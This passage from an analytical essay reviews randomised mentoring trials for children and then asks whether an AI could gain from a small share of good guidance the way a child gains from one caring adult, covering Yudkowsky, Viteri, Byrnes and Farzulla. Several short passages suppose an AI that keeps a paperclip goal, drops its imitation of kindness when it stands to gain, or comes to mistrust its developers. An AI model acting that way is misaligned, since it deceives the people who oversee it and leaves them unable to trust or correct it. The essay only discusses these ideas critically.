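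The institution's staff also provided about three times as many hours per child as the mentor, yet the children in their care did badly. The staff worked in shifts and spent much of their time on feeding and washing, so it must also matter what an adult does with the time and whether it is always the same adult. Mentors may still help, because their two hours all go to one child.

Neither study shows whether those two hours would be enough. To find out, the Bucharest researchers would have needed a third group of children who stayed in the institutions but had regular visits from one devoted person. The nine Iowa children with a close bond come closest to such a group, but the women who loved them lived on the same ward rather than visiting.

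## Trials that gave children a mentor

Researchers have used lotteries to decide which children get a mentor, so that they can test whether a few hours a week with one new adult can help. The largest of these trials was of Big Brothers Big Sisters of America, a charity that pairs children with adult volunteers.

### How the programme works

Most children join Big Brothers Big Sisters because a parent applies. Staff interview the parent and child, and check each volunteer's criminal record, references and home. They then look for a volunteer of the same sex who lives nearby and has similar interests. The family and the volunteer must both agree to the match. DuBois, Herrera and colleagues (2025) also report in *Randomized Controlled Trial of the Effects of the Big Brothers Big Sisters* that boys often wait longer because fewer men volunteer.

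During the first year, a caseworker contacts the mentor, the child and the parent every month to deal with any problems. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Big Brothers Big Sisters Community-Based Mentoring* (2026) puts the total cost at about $4,000 to $6,000 per child. The volunteers are unpaid, so most of that money pays for staff.

Mentors and children mostly eat out, watch films, play games or do sport together. The agencies in the 1991 trial told volunteers not to act as tutors or buy expensive presents, so any benefit is unlikely to come from extra lessons or money. The agencies typically asked for one four-hour outing a week for at least a year. Bell and Petkova (2023), in *The Long-Term Impacts of Mentors*, estimate that a pair spent about 220 hours together in all, or 3% of the time an average parent would spend with the child.

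Agencies now ask less of mentors, and none of those in the newer trial required more than two meetings a month. Of the matched children who answered a survey after 18 months, 40% said they met their mentor at least every other week and 28% said less than once a month. The average first match lasted 22.5 months, which would come to 135 hours at two three-hour meetings a month.

### The 1991 trial

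Between October 1991 and February 1993, eight agencies enrolled 1,138 young people aged 10 to 16. Of those whom Bell and Petkova later traced, 39% had a family history of substance abuse and 29% had a family history of domestic violence. A lottery assigned half of the 1,138 to get a mentor as soon as the agency could find one, and the other half to wait 18 months. The agencies found mentors for 78% of the first group.

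*Does Mentoring Work?* (Grossman and Tierney, 1998) reports the 18-month results. In the mentoring group, 6% had started using illegal drugs, compared with 12% of the waiting group. Mentored children reported hitting someone an average of 1.8 times in the past year, compared with 2.7 times in the waiting group. Fewer mentored children had started drinking (19% against 27%) and their grades were slightly higher, but these two differences narrowly missed statistical significance.

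These figures include the 22% who never got a mentor. If the offer alone had no effect on them, the drop in drug use among those who got one would be 6 ÷ 0.78, or about 8 percentage points.

The trial found no effect on stealing, damaging property, time spent on homework, self-worth or self-confidence. The self-worth result is surprising because people often assume that a caring adult helps by making a child feel valued.

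Arnold Ventures counts 48 outcomes, with significant benefits on eight. If mentoring did nothing, about one of the 48 tests would show a significant benefit by chance, so chance could explain some of the eight but probably not all. The young people reported their own behaviour, and those who liked their mentors may not have wanted to admit to fighting. The interviewers also knew who had been offered a mentor.

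Bell and Petkova reanalysed 21 of the behaviours. Only three differed significantly between the groups, but 18 favoured mentoring. When Bell and Petkova randomly shuffled the young people between the groups, a result that lopsided turned up in no more than 3 of every 1,000 shuffles. A test that ignored the direction of the differences found nothing significant. They also added the behaviours into a single score, on which the mentoring group did better by 0.54 points, or about 0.19 standard deviations, judging from the published margin of error.

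### College and earnings twenty years later

Two teams later looked for lasting effects. One of them, DuBois, Herrera and Rivera (2018), surveyed the original participants as adults for *Investigation of Long-Term Effects of the Big Brothers Big Sisters Community-Based Mentoring Program*, but only 296 answered. The responses suggested that fewer of the mentoring group had been arrested as juveniles, and showed no significant difference in adult arrests. Both results are weak evidence because more than two thirds of the sample is missing.

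The survey is also useful because it helps show that the two groups still differed a good deal in how much mentoring they got, even though the waiting group could apply for a mentor once the 18 months were over. From the survey and some agency records, the researchers estimated that 57% of the mentoring group had at some point had a match that lasted a year or more, compared with 8.5% of the waiting group.

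Bell and Petkova avoided missing answers by linking the participants to US tax records. They found 883 people, or 92% of those interviewed at 18 months. Colleges file a tax form for their students, and 61% of the mentoring group had one, compared with 51% of the waiting group. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 3.5 to 16. The form shows that someone enrolled, sometimes on a vocational course, but not that they graduated.

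This is the best evidence that a mentor can change how a child's life turns out, because the lottery was fair and the outcome does not depend on anyone's memory. But it may be fragile. DuBois and colleagues point out that in a 2024 version of Bell and Petkova's paper, the difference is not significant with the full set of control variables. A lottery should make the groups similar without such adjustments, but in a sample of this size they can still differ by chance.

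The trial provides very little evidence about earnings. Between the ages of 25 and 30, the mentoring group earned about 5% less than the waiting group, with a confidence interval from 28% less to 17% more. Bell and Petkova explain why the trial could not have detected a realistic gain. If mentoring sent an extra 10% of the group to college for two years, and each year of college raised a person's pay by 10%, average pay across the whole group would rise by only 2%.

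### Where the 15% rise in earnings comes from

In a press release, *First-of-its-kind study reveals mentorship as a cost-effective solution* (2025), Big Brothers Big Sisters of America said that mentoring had raised earnings by 15% between the ages of 20 and 25. The charity described the research as building on the 1991 trial, so a reader could easily assume that the figure came from that trial's lottery. Its chief executive, Artis Stevens, went further in an interview with the American radio programme Marketplace (2025), claiming a 15% boost in lifetime earnings compared with a control group.

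The figure comes mostly from a different comparison, in which no lottery decided who got a mentor. Bell and Petkova obtained the records of 4,067 young people, nearly all boys, who had applied to the charity's Boston agency. In their early twenties, the 2,864 who had been given a mentor earned about 20% more than those who never got one, at a time when the average was only about $10,000 a year.

Bell and Petkova then averaged the Boston result with the trial's, giving more weight to the more precise estimate:

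| | Estimated effect on earnings | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 trial (lottery) | −5% | 0.21 | −1% |
| Boston applicants (no lottery) | +20% | 0.79 | +16% |
| Combined | | | +15% |

The whole rise therefore comes from Boston, and the trial's result reduces it slightly. Weighting by precision makes sense only if both estimates are unbiased, because a large biased sample gives a precise but wrong estimate.

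The Boston comparison could be biased in either direction. A determined mother may have pressed the agency for a mentor and also pushed her son to find a job, or caseworkers may have tried hardest to find mentors for the boys with the most problems. Bell and Petkova compared applicants from the same small neighbourhoods and adjusted for parents' income, but they could not see the caseworkers' notes on each child because the agency had destroyed them.

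Their main defence is that the Boston method gives a similar answer to the lottery on college attendance, a rise of 7 percentage points against the lottery's 10. That is some reassurance about college, but the two estimates for earnings are 25 percentage points apart. If both measured the same effect, chance would produce a gap that large only about 6% of the time. The trial measured earnings at older ages, which might explain some of the gap. In the abstract of an earlier draft, *Long-Term Impacts of Mentoring for Disadvantaged Youth* (2023), Bell and Petkova use only the trial's results and call the effects on earnings imprecise.

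The press release also claimed that mentored youth are 20% more likely to attend college. That figure matches the trial, since 61% is about a fifth more than 51%.

### The newer trial

Between 2018 and 2020, 17 agencies in 13 states enrolled a new group of children aged 10 and over. DuBois and colleagues analysed 1,353 of them. A lottery assigned 1,011 to the mentoring group and 342 to a control group that could not get a mentor from the charity for four years. The agencies found mentors for 68% of the mentoring group. DuBois chairs the charity's research advisory committee and Herrera is a member, but they registered their hypotheses publicly before the trial began, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards.

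They named four primary outcomes, the ones by which they would mainly judge the programme. The table gives the results after four years.

| | Mentoring group | Control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent behaviour, past 2.5 years | 29.6% | 43.0% | 0.0005 |
| Regular substance use, past 6 months | 18.2% | 31.4% | below 0.0001 |
| Property offences, past 2.5 years | 26.4% | 34.1% | 0.029 |
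| Arrest, past 4 years | 9.4% | 13.4% | 0.58 |

The differences in violence and substance use are large for a programme of this kind. For every eight children offered a mentor, about one fewer was violent. The result for property offences is borderline. DuBois and colleagues report that it lost significance when they corrected for testing four outcomes. Under the usual form of the correction they name, however, a p-value of 0.029, the third smallest of the four, would just pass. The journal version, by DuBois, Herrera and Rivera (*Annals of the New York Academy of Sciences*, 2026), also lists property offences as not significant.

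Mentoring had no significant effect on arrests, the only primary outcome taken from official records. The children and their parents reported the others. The researchers had arrest records for only about 73% of the sample, and few children had been arrested, so the result is very uncertain. Based on a calculation from the p-value, the odds of arrest in the mentoring group could be anywhere from a fifth of the control group's to more than double.

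The early result on arrests had looked better. After 18 months, fewer families in the mentoring group reported that their child had been arrested, a statistically significant difference. Arnold Ventures, which paid for the trial, announced the interim findings in *At Big Brothers Big Sisters, Mentorship Moves the Needle* as "clear evidence of the program's impact on delinquency and crime prevention". Official records, which arrived later, showed arrests for 4.5% of the mentoring group and 8.3% of the control group in those 18 months, a difference that was not statistically significant.

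DuBois and colleagues suggest that courts may have erased some arrests from the records, and that arrests depend on the police as well as on what a child does. Both are plausible, but families in the mentoring group may also have been less willing to report trouble, which would affect the results for violence and substance use too. The researchers think such underreporting is unlikely because most matches had ended by the four-year survey.

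Missing answers could also have skewed the results, since at least one survey came back for 75% of the mentoring group and 84% of the control group. They probably don't explain the result for violence, because among those who did answer, the mentoring group had started out slightly more violent than the control group (37% against 34%), which would make the programme look worse.

The mentoring group also did better on many secondary outcomes, including depressive symptoms, grades and hopes for the future. About 17% had thought about suicide, compared with 28% of the control group, though the difference in suicide attempts was not significant. The trial can't yet confirm the earlier result on college, because only 193 participants were old enough for the question to apply.

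### What an effect of 0.2 means

Two meta-analyses have estimated the average effect of mentoring. *How Effective Are Mentoring Programs for Youth?* (DuBois, Portillo and colleagues, 2011) combined 73 evaluations, and *The Effects of Youth Mentoring Programs* (Raposa, Rhodes and colleagues, 2019) combined newer ones. Both found an average effect of about 0.2 standard deviations, close to the effect on the behaviour score in the 1991 trial.

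Suppose that scores for good behaviour follow a bell curve, and that mentoring moves the whole curve up by 0.2 standard deviations. Then 58 of every 100 mentored children would score above the unmentored average, compared with 50 of every 100 unmentored children, because 58% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.2 standard deviations below its average.

The distributions of scores for mentored and unmentored children would overlap by 92%. If we picked one child from each group at random, the mentored child would have the better score 56% of the time.

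A shift this small can still matter for serious problems. If the worst-scoring 20% of unmentored children get into trouble, a shift of 0.2 would reduce that share to about 15%. That is five fewer in every hundred, so a programme would have to mentor about 20 children to keep one out of trouble. At Arnold Ventures' figures, that would cost between $80,000 and $120,000, not counting any benefit to the other 19.

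An average gain of 0.2 standard deviations could mean that every child gained 0.2, or that one child in five gained a full standard deviation and the other four gained nothing. In the second case, a mentor would matter a great deal to a few children. Because the average fits both cases, neither the 58% nor the 8% can be read as the share of children whom mentoring helped. Meldrum and Lyons (2026), in *Exploring Profiles of Risk and Protective Factors Among Youth Mentees*, describe the past effects of mentoring as positive but moderate, with evidence that they differ from child to child. DuBois and colleagues add that past research tends to find larger effects among children with more behaviour problems or more risks in their lives, which would be a form of buffering.

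The average is an imperfect estimate because many of the evaluations did not assign children by lottery, many were small, and some programmes combined mentoring with other help. It may also understate the effect on children who got a mentor. If 70% of the children offered a mentor got one, and the offer had an average effect of 0.2 but did nothing for the other 30%, the effect on those who got a mentor would be 0.29. That would put 61% of them above the unmentored average.

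For comparison, foster care in Bucharest raised IQ by about half a standard deviation.

### Trials that found no benefit, or harm

Chance UK, a London charity, paired primary school children who had behaviour problems with trained volunteers for about a year. *The Effectiveness of a Community-Based Mentoring Program for Children Aged 5–11 Years* (Axford, Bjornstad and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of the programme with 246 children. The programme had no significant effect on the children's difficulties as rated by their parents. A trial of that size has a margin of error of about 0.25 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed an effect of 0.2. The result still counts against the hope that mentoring works especially well for children who already behave badly.

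The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began in Massachusetts in 1939, is more troubling. Researchers matched boys in pairs by background and temperament, then tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get help. Counsellors visited the chosen boys about twice a month for an average of five years. They befriended the boys, helped their families, and arranged tutoring, medical care and summer camps.

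Joan McCord traced the 506 participants in middle age and published the results in *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (1978). The men who had received help were no better off on any measure, and they were more likely to have committed a second crime, to show signs of alcoholism or serious mental illness, and to have died young. Yet about two thirds of those who answered her questions said the programme had helped them.

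That last finding also matters for surveys that ask adults to recall a trusted adult from childhood. These men remembered their counsellors fondly and sincerely said they had benefited, but the comparison with the other boys showed that they hadn't.

The programme provided much more than a friendly adult, so the counsellors may not have caused the harm. Later analysis pointed to the summer camps, where boys may have picked up bad habits from each other. Bell and Petkova mention the study as an example of help that did harm. They suggest that a mentor could also hurt a child by raising unrealistic hopes, making him more aware of his hardship, or letting him down.

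Some evidence supports the last of these. In *The Test of Time* (2002), Grossman and Rhodes went back to the 1991 trial and grouped the mentored children by how long their matches lasted. Children whose matches lasted a year or more improved in the most ways. Those whose matches ended within three months came to think less of themselves and of their ability at school, compared with similar children in the waiting group.

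Matches did not break up at random, and a child who was already losing confidence may have been harder to befriend. Grossman and Rhodes could only partly correct for this. Still, the child is often not the reason a match ends. In the newer trial, agencies attributed more than half of the endings to the volunteer, who had moved away, run out of time, lost touch or felt that the pair were incompatible.

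Being promised a mentor and never getting one may also harm children. DuBois and colleagues cite a trial of a violence prevention programme in which children who were supposed to get a mentor but didn't may have become more aggressive than similar children in the control group. If so, the usual calculation wrongly assumes that the offer has no effect on unmatched children, and so underestimates the effect on matched children.

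### Are assigned volunteers a fair test?

Some mentoring trials found benefits, even though a volunteer starts as a stranger and usually leaves within a few years. Even a weak relationship with a caring adult therefore seems able to help. If the trials had found no benefits, a devoted grandmother might still matter, because her relationship with the child is typically closer and longer.

The relationships were often good. In the newer trial, matched children rated their closeness to their mentor at about 7.5 out of 10, and 60% rated it at least 8.

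The trials are also less fair because most of the children already had a caring adult. At enrollment in the newer trial, about 60% of each group had a very important adult in their lives besides their parents, and nearly all had a parent who cared enough to apply. After four years, the mentoring group was only slightly more likely to have an adult outside the family they could talk to about the future, and the difference was not significant. So the trial mostly measured the effect of one more adult. A mentor might matter much more to a child with no caring adult, but such a child is also unlikely to have anyone to apply for them.

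Researchers have studied natural mentors, adults whom a young person gets to know outside a mentoring programme. Kraft, Bolves and Hurd (2023), in *How Informal Mentoring by Teachers, Counselors, and Coaches Supports Students' Long-Run Academic Success*, used a survey that followed a national sample of American pupils from the mid-1990s. They estimate that having a mentor at school raised college attendance by 9.4 percentage points, with the largest effects among poorer pupils. Their methods of allowing for family background included comparing twins.

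Bell and Petkova note that this is close to the 10 points in their trial, and suggest that artificial mentoring may work as well as natural mentoring. The match could easily be a coincidence, because the trial's interval runs from 3.5 to 16 points.

The estimate for natural mentors could also be too high. Even within a pair of twins, the one who is keener on school may get both the mentor and the college place. Memory is another problem, because the survey asked about mentors when participants were 18 to 26, according to FutureEd, an education policy centre at Georgetown University. By then many already knew whether they had got into college, and those who had may be more likely to remember the teacher who wrote their reference as a mentor than those who were rejected.

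Natural mentoring is closer to the relationship in the claim about one caring adult, but assigned mentoring makes it easier to test whether having a mentor improves children's outcomes. A trial could combine the two by asking every child to name an adult they already like, then choosing by lottery which of those adults get training, expenses and a caseworker.

### Stability or amount of contact

Werner stressed a stable bond, and many programmes ask volunteers to commit for at least a year. It is hard to tell whether stability itself matters, because a longer match usually also means more hours together. Among the Boston applicants, each extra year with a mentor was associated with a rise of 1.6 percentage points in college attendance. Among those who had a mentor, the rise was 0.9 points. A child with a settled home is likely to keep a mentor longer and to do better anyway.

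Bell and Petkova looked for cases in which something other than the child decided how long a match lasted. They compared siblings whose matches lasted different lengths of time and examined matches that ended because the volunteer moved house. The estimates were still positive but no longer significant.

The two American trials provide slight evidence in favour of stability. Most agencies in the 1991 trial asked for weekly meetings, while pairs in the newer one met less often but stayed together for nearly two years on average. The newer trial found effects on violence and property offences after four years that it had not found after 18 months. However, by then more of the children had reached the age at which serious violence usually starts. A long relationship also does not guarantee a good result, since the Cambridge-Somerville counsellors stayed for an average of five years.

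A proper test would hold total mentoring hours constant. One group could see a mentor for four hours a week for one year, and another for one hour a week for four years, so that both received 208 hours. If the second group did better, stability would be the more likely reason, although those children would also have had a mentor at more of the ages when problems tend to arise.

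## Whether an AI can be raised like a child

The mentoring trials suggest that a few hours a week with one adult can do a child some good. Perhaps, then, a small amount of good guidance could do the same for an AI that learns mostly from poor text. The argument has three premises:

1. One good relationship improves how a child turns out, even if most of the child's other influences are bad.
2. It does so because the child gives it more weight than its share of the child's experience.
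3. An AI in training would give good guidance extra weight in the same way.

The evidence for the first premise is reasonable, though the benefits look modest and the twin studies leave some doubt. The second premise is much less certain, because an adult such as a foster parent can help by supplying most of a child's experience, even if that adult's influence has no special weight.

If good guidance makes up a share s of a learner's experience, and each hour of it counts w times as much as any other hour, its share of the total influence is ws/(ws + 1 − s). When s is 3%, good guidance has 3% of the influence if all hours count equally and 24% if each good hour counts ten times as much. For it to reach half, w must be about 32. Real influence is surely more complicated, and nobody has measured w for a child.

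### What could give one adult extra weight

One candidate is attachment, the strong bond between a young child and their caregiver. *Attachment*, a textbook chapter, attributes the bond to an evolved desire for closeness rather than to learning by association. A child who runs to one particular person when frightened may also pay more attention to what that person says and does.

Another is selective trust, young children's habit of believing some people more than others. *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005) reports three experiments on it with 119 preschoolers. In one, children watched two strangers name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. The strangers then gave different names for objects the children didn't recognise. Four-year-olds preferred to ask and believe the stranger who had been right, but three-year-olds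 did not. Both ages preferred a speaker who knew the names to one who admitted not knowing.

Three-year-olds do better when the two speakers are easier to tell apart. In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) found that three-year-olds believed a speaker who was always right over one who was always wrong 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If the better speaker made even one mistake in four, the three-year-olds chose at random. Four-year-olds still believed that speaker 80% of the time when the other speaker was always wrong, so they seem to keep a rough count of errors.

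Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Choosing your informant*, then tested accuracy against familiarity. They showed 61 children films in which their own teacher and a teacher they didn't know disagreed about unfamiliar objects. Next, one teacher named four everyday objects correctly and the other misnamed them, for example calling a brush a plate. The children then chose between the teachers again. The table shows how often they chose their own teacher, averaged across the questions about whom to ask and whom to believe.

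| Age | Own teacher right: before | After | Own teacher wrong: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 66% | 68% | 60% |
| 4 | 66% | 93% | 64% | 49% |
| 5 | 78% | 89% | 78% | 18% |

Each row compares two groups of only 10 or 11 children, and the fall among four-year-olds was not statistically significant. But the result for five-year-olds is clear. They came to prefer a near-stranger to their own teacher after the teacher made just four silly mistakes.

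The youngest children stayed loyal to their own teacher, and misremembering how accurate the teachers had been seems to have helped them do so. Just after the teachers named the objects, three-year-olds whose own teacher had been wrong answered 67% of questions about the teachers' accuracy correctly. After four more rounds with unfamiliar objects, they answered only 27% correctly, often because they now thought their own teacher had done well.

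Attachment also affects whom a child believes. In *Young children's trust in their mothers' claims* (Corriveau, Harris and colleagues, 2009), 147 children heard their mother and a stranger disagree. They generally believed their mother when the evidence fitted both claims equally well, and the stranger when it favoured the stranger's claim. Securely attached children were especially good at switching in this way. Children with an avoidant attachment relied on their mother less, whatever the evidence, and those with a resistant attachment relied on her more.

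So children do give some people more weight than others, which gives the second premise some support. But these experiments are about the names of objects, and a child who trusts a teacher on what to call a sprinkler may not copy how the teacher handles anger. Both speakers also made the same number of statements, so the experiments don't measure how much influence a good speaker has when children hear a bad one far more often.

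A bigger problem is that children don't reserve this extra weight for good people. According to *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, children from age four tend to believe people who are older, stronger, nicer or more familiar than others. In a violent home, the most familiar person may be the violent one. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, point out that judging people by their accuracy requires knowing the truth independently. A child can check who names a spoon correctly, but will find it much harder to check whether hitting people is a normal way to end an argument if everyone at home does it.

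### The detached lever

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, attacked the comparison between AI and children in 2008. His essay *Detached Lever Fallacy*, now on the website Read the Sequences, takes its name from an old television show in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through solid objects. Their captain removes the lever that controls this ability and installs it on his own ship, which can then do the same. In reality, the lever would do nothing without the machinery it was connected to.

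Yudkowsky thinks that when a kind upbringing produces a kind adult, we credit the upbringing alone. On his account, we notice loving care because some parents are kind and others cruel, and we overlook the machinery in the child's brain because nearly every child has it.

He supports this with a point from biology. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs more complex genes than one that always has thick fur, because it must also sense the cold and respond to it. Someone who saw only the cold and then the fur might think the cold alone caused the fur. In the same way, a fish raised by a human family would not pick up the family's religion, and a child who becomes kind in response to kindness needs the genes for that response.

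Children also don't always copy what they experience. Those who grow up hearing a mixture of broken languages turn it into a new language with a proper grammar that nobody around them spoke. Yudkowsky suggests that humans evolved to return kindness for kindness and hatred for hatred because this helps them in repeated dealings with others. Even so, too much unconditional kindness can produce a spoiled child, and many abused children grow up to be decent adults.

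He concludes that the same care may not have the same result on a different mind. If an AI's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, it will still want to make paperclips after being raised by loving parents. He accepts that an AI could have the same machinery as a child, but someone would have to build it in. A programmer who knew how to make an AI become kind in response to good parents would find it easier to make the AI kind regardless of its upbringing.

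The objection reveals a gap in the human evidence, because every child in Kauai, Bucharest and the mentoring trials had a human brain. Researchers compared different amounts of care for the same kind of learner. Even a perfect trial of mentoring would not show how a mind without human genes responds to a mentor.

The essay is out of date in one respect. Yudkowsky imagined programmers writing an AI's emotional responses line by line, but a language model learns its responses in training. A learner that responds to its environment can also be quite simple, since "copy whatever you are shown" is a very short rule, though a learner that followed it would copy the bad along with the good.

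### Models that imitate people

Language models learn from human writing, which sets them apart from arbitrary minds like the paperclip maker. To predict the next line of a memoir about a harsh father and a kind aunt, a model has to capture something about how people respond to harshness and kindness. It may have picked up a rough copy of the mechanisms behind those responses from the text, even though no one designed it to.

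Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this in *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a little kindness and a few lectures on the golden rule won't give an AI human morality. The Soviet Union could not produce perfectly selfless citizens through education, even though it was working with human brains. Human brains are predisposed to learn both cruelty and kindness, and an AI with a different structure and origin would respond differently to the same lessons.

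They also point out that imitating a trait is different from having it, as an AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't become drunk. The difference matters less if we care mainly about behaviour. An AI that drove a car exactly as a drunk person would be as dangerous as a drunk driver. Likewise, an AI that reliably imitated a kind person would be useful whether or not it had any kind feelings. The difficulty is making the imitation reliable, because it might break down in a situation unlike anything in the training text, or when the AI has something to gain by dropping it.

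A related hope is that AI will care for humans as a child cares for its parents. *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, also on the If Anyone Builds It site, points out that almost all mammals and birds look after their young, but the young look after their parents in only a few species. Humans probably evolved to look after their parents because they have long childhoods and live in groups where grandparents help to raise children. None of this is likely to apply to an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that training on human text will give an AI preferences related to human ones only in a strange and complicated way.

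That last claim is a prediction about training, and comparing species can't settle it. Human writing gives language models a connection to people that a bird doesn't have. But even a model that imitated people perfectly wouldn't necessarily give extra weight to the good ones.

### What the training rule does

Scott Viteri argues in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* that nurture matters more than nature for a sufficiently capable AI. He counts the training data and training procedure as nurture, and the hardware and basic learning method as nature.

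Viteri's main reason is that minds that work well tend to become alike. For example, different neural networks that recognise images accurately often develop similar detectors for curves. He thinks values converge too, because large societies need cooperation. If octopuses built advanced AI, they would first have needed factories and worldwide trade, and he expects they would have fairly human values by then. He also observes that the best way to predict what a language model will write about ancient Rome is to read about ancient Rome, rather than study the model's internal numbers. He concludes that AI safety researchers should try to be good parents.

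Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that a rock raised by a loving family just sits there. An environment teaches a learner nothing until someone specifies how to turn events into losses or rewards, the numbers that training tries to lower or raise. Children play together because they want to, and that drive comes from their brains rather than their environment.

Byrnes then imagined an AI that lived with a loving mother and was trained only to predict what comes next. When she began "How are", it would learn to continue "you doing, my sweet child?" So it would learn to produce the mother's words rather than a child's reply. If it had an internal signal for hunger, training would teach it to ignore the signal because it doesn't help predict what other people say.

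Viteri answered that developers could separate what the AI observes from what it does, and train it to predict only the observations. In a note added to his post, he accepted that the programmer has to put something in, though he thinks a little is enough. The disagreement is partly about words, since Viteri counts the training procedure as nurture. But Byrnes is right that choosing kind companions or good text is only part of an upbringing. The result also depends on the rule that determines what the learner takes from them, and a human child is born with much of that rule.

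Byrnes also argued that human personality depends mostly on genes and hardly at all on how parents raise a child, except in cases of serious abuse or neglect. That exception covers many of the children in the resilience research, so his argument weakens the first premise less than it might seem to.

Another of his examples bears directly on the third premise, although he used it for a different purpose. Suppose B follows the letter A 99.9% of the time in the training text, and C follows it 0.1% of the time. A model that learns to predict this text will give B a probability of 99.9% after A, even if C is the wiser choice.

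This follows from how developers usually score predictions. If good advice follows a given question a share s of the time, and the model gives it a probability q, the average loss is −s log q − (1 − s) log(1 − q), which is lowest when q equals s. So for a question that appears many times in the same form, plain prediction gives good advice a weight of exactly one.

A model's answers to questions that are not in its training text need not match the proportions in that text. The model can also use clues about who is writing. If kind answers usually appear under a doctor's name and cruel ones on an anonymous forum, it can learn to produce either, depending on the prompt. This is a little like selective trust, in which a child decides which person to believe, except that the model learns to continue both people's writing.

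Fine-tuning can give good examples influence far out of proportion to their number, because developers train on them last and can repeat them as often as they like. This extra influence comes from the developers, and a child with one good teacher has nobody to add it.

### Childhood trauma as poor training data

The comparison can also run from AI to children. Farzulla (2026), in *Training Data and the Maladaptive Mind*, proposes that childhood trauma is what a learning system picks up from bad training data. The paper matches four kinds of hardship with four problems in machine learning:

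- Harsh punishment is like an extreme penalty on one example, which also changes behaviour that nobody meant to punish.
- Inconsistent care is like noisy data, in which the same action is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.
- Emotional neglect is like data with no positive examples.
- A sheltered childhood is like a narrow dataset, which leaves the learner unprepared for anything new.

In Farzulla's account, a supportive adult helps by providing different training data, so the child doesn't "overfit" to troubled parents. Overfitting means learning the quirks of the training examples so closely that the lessons fail elsewhere. For instance, a girl who has become expert at managing her mother's moods may try to manage a calm friend's moods too. Farzulla cites Masten's 2001 review for the claim that such an adult is the strongest protective factor, but Masten did not rank the factors.

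Farzulla tested the idea by training small neural networks on artificial data. Networks trained on 2, 5 or 10 simulated caregivers then made predictions about 50 new ones. The gap between their errors on new and familiar caregivers was 64% smaller with 10 caregivers than with 2. This is expected, since more examples usually give a better estimate. The result is also weak evidence about the effect of one good adult among several bad ones, because Farzulla varied the number of caregivers and not how good they were.

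In another test, Farzulla multiplied the penalty on a few examples by up to 1,000 and measured the gradient, which the training procedure uses to adjust the network. At the highest multiplier, the gradients for those examples were about 1,250 times as large as for normal ones. Multiplying a penalty by 1,000 also multiplies its gradient by 1,000, so a result like this was almost inevitable, but Farzulla treats it as confirmation that extreme penalties destabilise learning.

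In the most relevant test, Farzulla trained a network on 10,000 "trauma" examples and then on 150 "therapy" examples, 1.5% of the total. When the second stage used only the therapy examples and made large adjustments, the network's error on the original patterns rose 124-fold. A small set of late examples can therefore overwrite much of what a network learned earlier. But the network had no mechanism for distinguishing good examples from harmful ones, so 150 harmful examples at the same stage could have changed a well-trained network just as much.

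Farzulla calls these experiments "existence proofs" rather than simulations of human development. They show that the four problems can occur in simple networks, but none of them uses data from children. Psychologists had already described inconsistent parenting, and calling it a "noisy training signal" doesn't show that it affects a child the way a noisy signal affects a network. Farzulla also notes that standard techniques, such as limiting the size of each adjustment, can prevent some of these failures in machines. This supports Byrnes's point that the effect of bad data depends on the training rule.

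A useful test of the idea is whether a parent's problems affect children less when other adults care for them more than six hours a week. But if a second adult helps only by adding variety to the child's experience, two hours a week should have a small effect. Taken literally, the theory doesn't explain why one adult would matter more than their share of that experience.

### What an experiment would have to find

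To test the third premise, researchers could train copies of one model on the same amount of text, varying only the share of good guidance. They would first measure how well the model behaves when trained on no good guidance and when trained on good guidance alone. If 3% good guidance closed about 3% of the gap between the two, the guidance would carry no extra weight. If it closed 24%, its weight would be about ten, by the formula given earlier.

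Researchers would also need to run the experiment in reverse, with 3% bad guidance in otherwise good text. If good guidance counts ten times as much as bad, the bad text should have only about 0.3% of the influence. If it had 24% instead, a little bad guidance would be as powerful as a little good, and the model would be responding strongly to any small, unusual set of examples.

The good guidance would also have to be spread throughout training and appear no more often than its share of the text. Otherwise, the researchers' schedule could explain its outsized influence. A schedule that gave a small amount of good text a large effect would still be valuable to developers, but it wouldn't be evidence that models learn from good guidance as children do.

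To look for something like trust, researchers could train some models on good advice from one consistent character, and others on the same advice scattered among hundreds of unrelated writers. If the models trained on the single character behaved better, the source of the advice would matter as well as its content. The researchers would then have to test the models on new problems, with prompts that never mention the character. They would need to check that the models hadn't only learned to imitate a kind person when a prompt calls for one, and everyone else the rest of the time.

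## Language models trained with a small share of good examples

A small share of good text in the training data should not dominate a model's output by default. In Byrnes's example from the comments on *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, the wiser letter makes up 0.1% of the text, so the model will write it only about once in a thousand tries. If developers set the model to give only its most likely answer, it will never write the wiser letter.

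A cue that marks the good source can change this. Suppose 1% of the training text is good advice, and every piece of it follows the same unusual symbol. The model learns one set of odds for text after the symbol and another for everything else. If developers then put the symbol at the start of every conversation, they will get good advice almost every time. This works because the symbol selects the good advice, not because the good advice outweighs the bad, and the model can still produce either.

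Models may also pick up unintended cues. The blog post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* cites evidence that they can learn to tell a document's quality without a label. It also raises the speculative concern that models could recognise AI-written stories about good AIs as fabricated and come to mistrust the people who supplied them.

Repeating good examples works by raising their share of the training data. If a model trains on the good 1% ten times and everything else once, that 1% becomes 10 parts in 109, or about 9%. Order also matters, because a small set of examples late in training can overwrite earlier learning, as in Farzulla's test.

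A minority of correct examples can also be enough if the errors differ from one another. Suppose a question has ten possible answers. The true one appears in 19% of the training text, and each of the nine wrong ones in 9%. Although 81% of the text is wrong, the true answer is still the most likely one, so a model that always gives its most likely answer will be right every time. The same model would always be wrong if that 81% all gave the same wrong answer.

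If the true answer appears in 19% of the text, it stops being the most common answer once any single wrong answer appears more often, which happens when only about a quarter of the errors are the same. With k equally common wrong answers, the true one needs a share above 1/(k + 1). That is 10% when there are nine wrong answers and 50% when there is only one.

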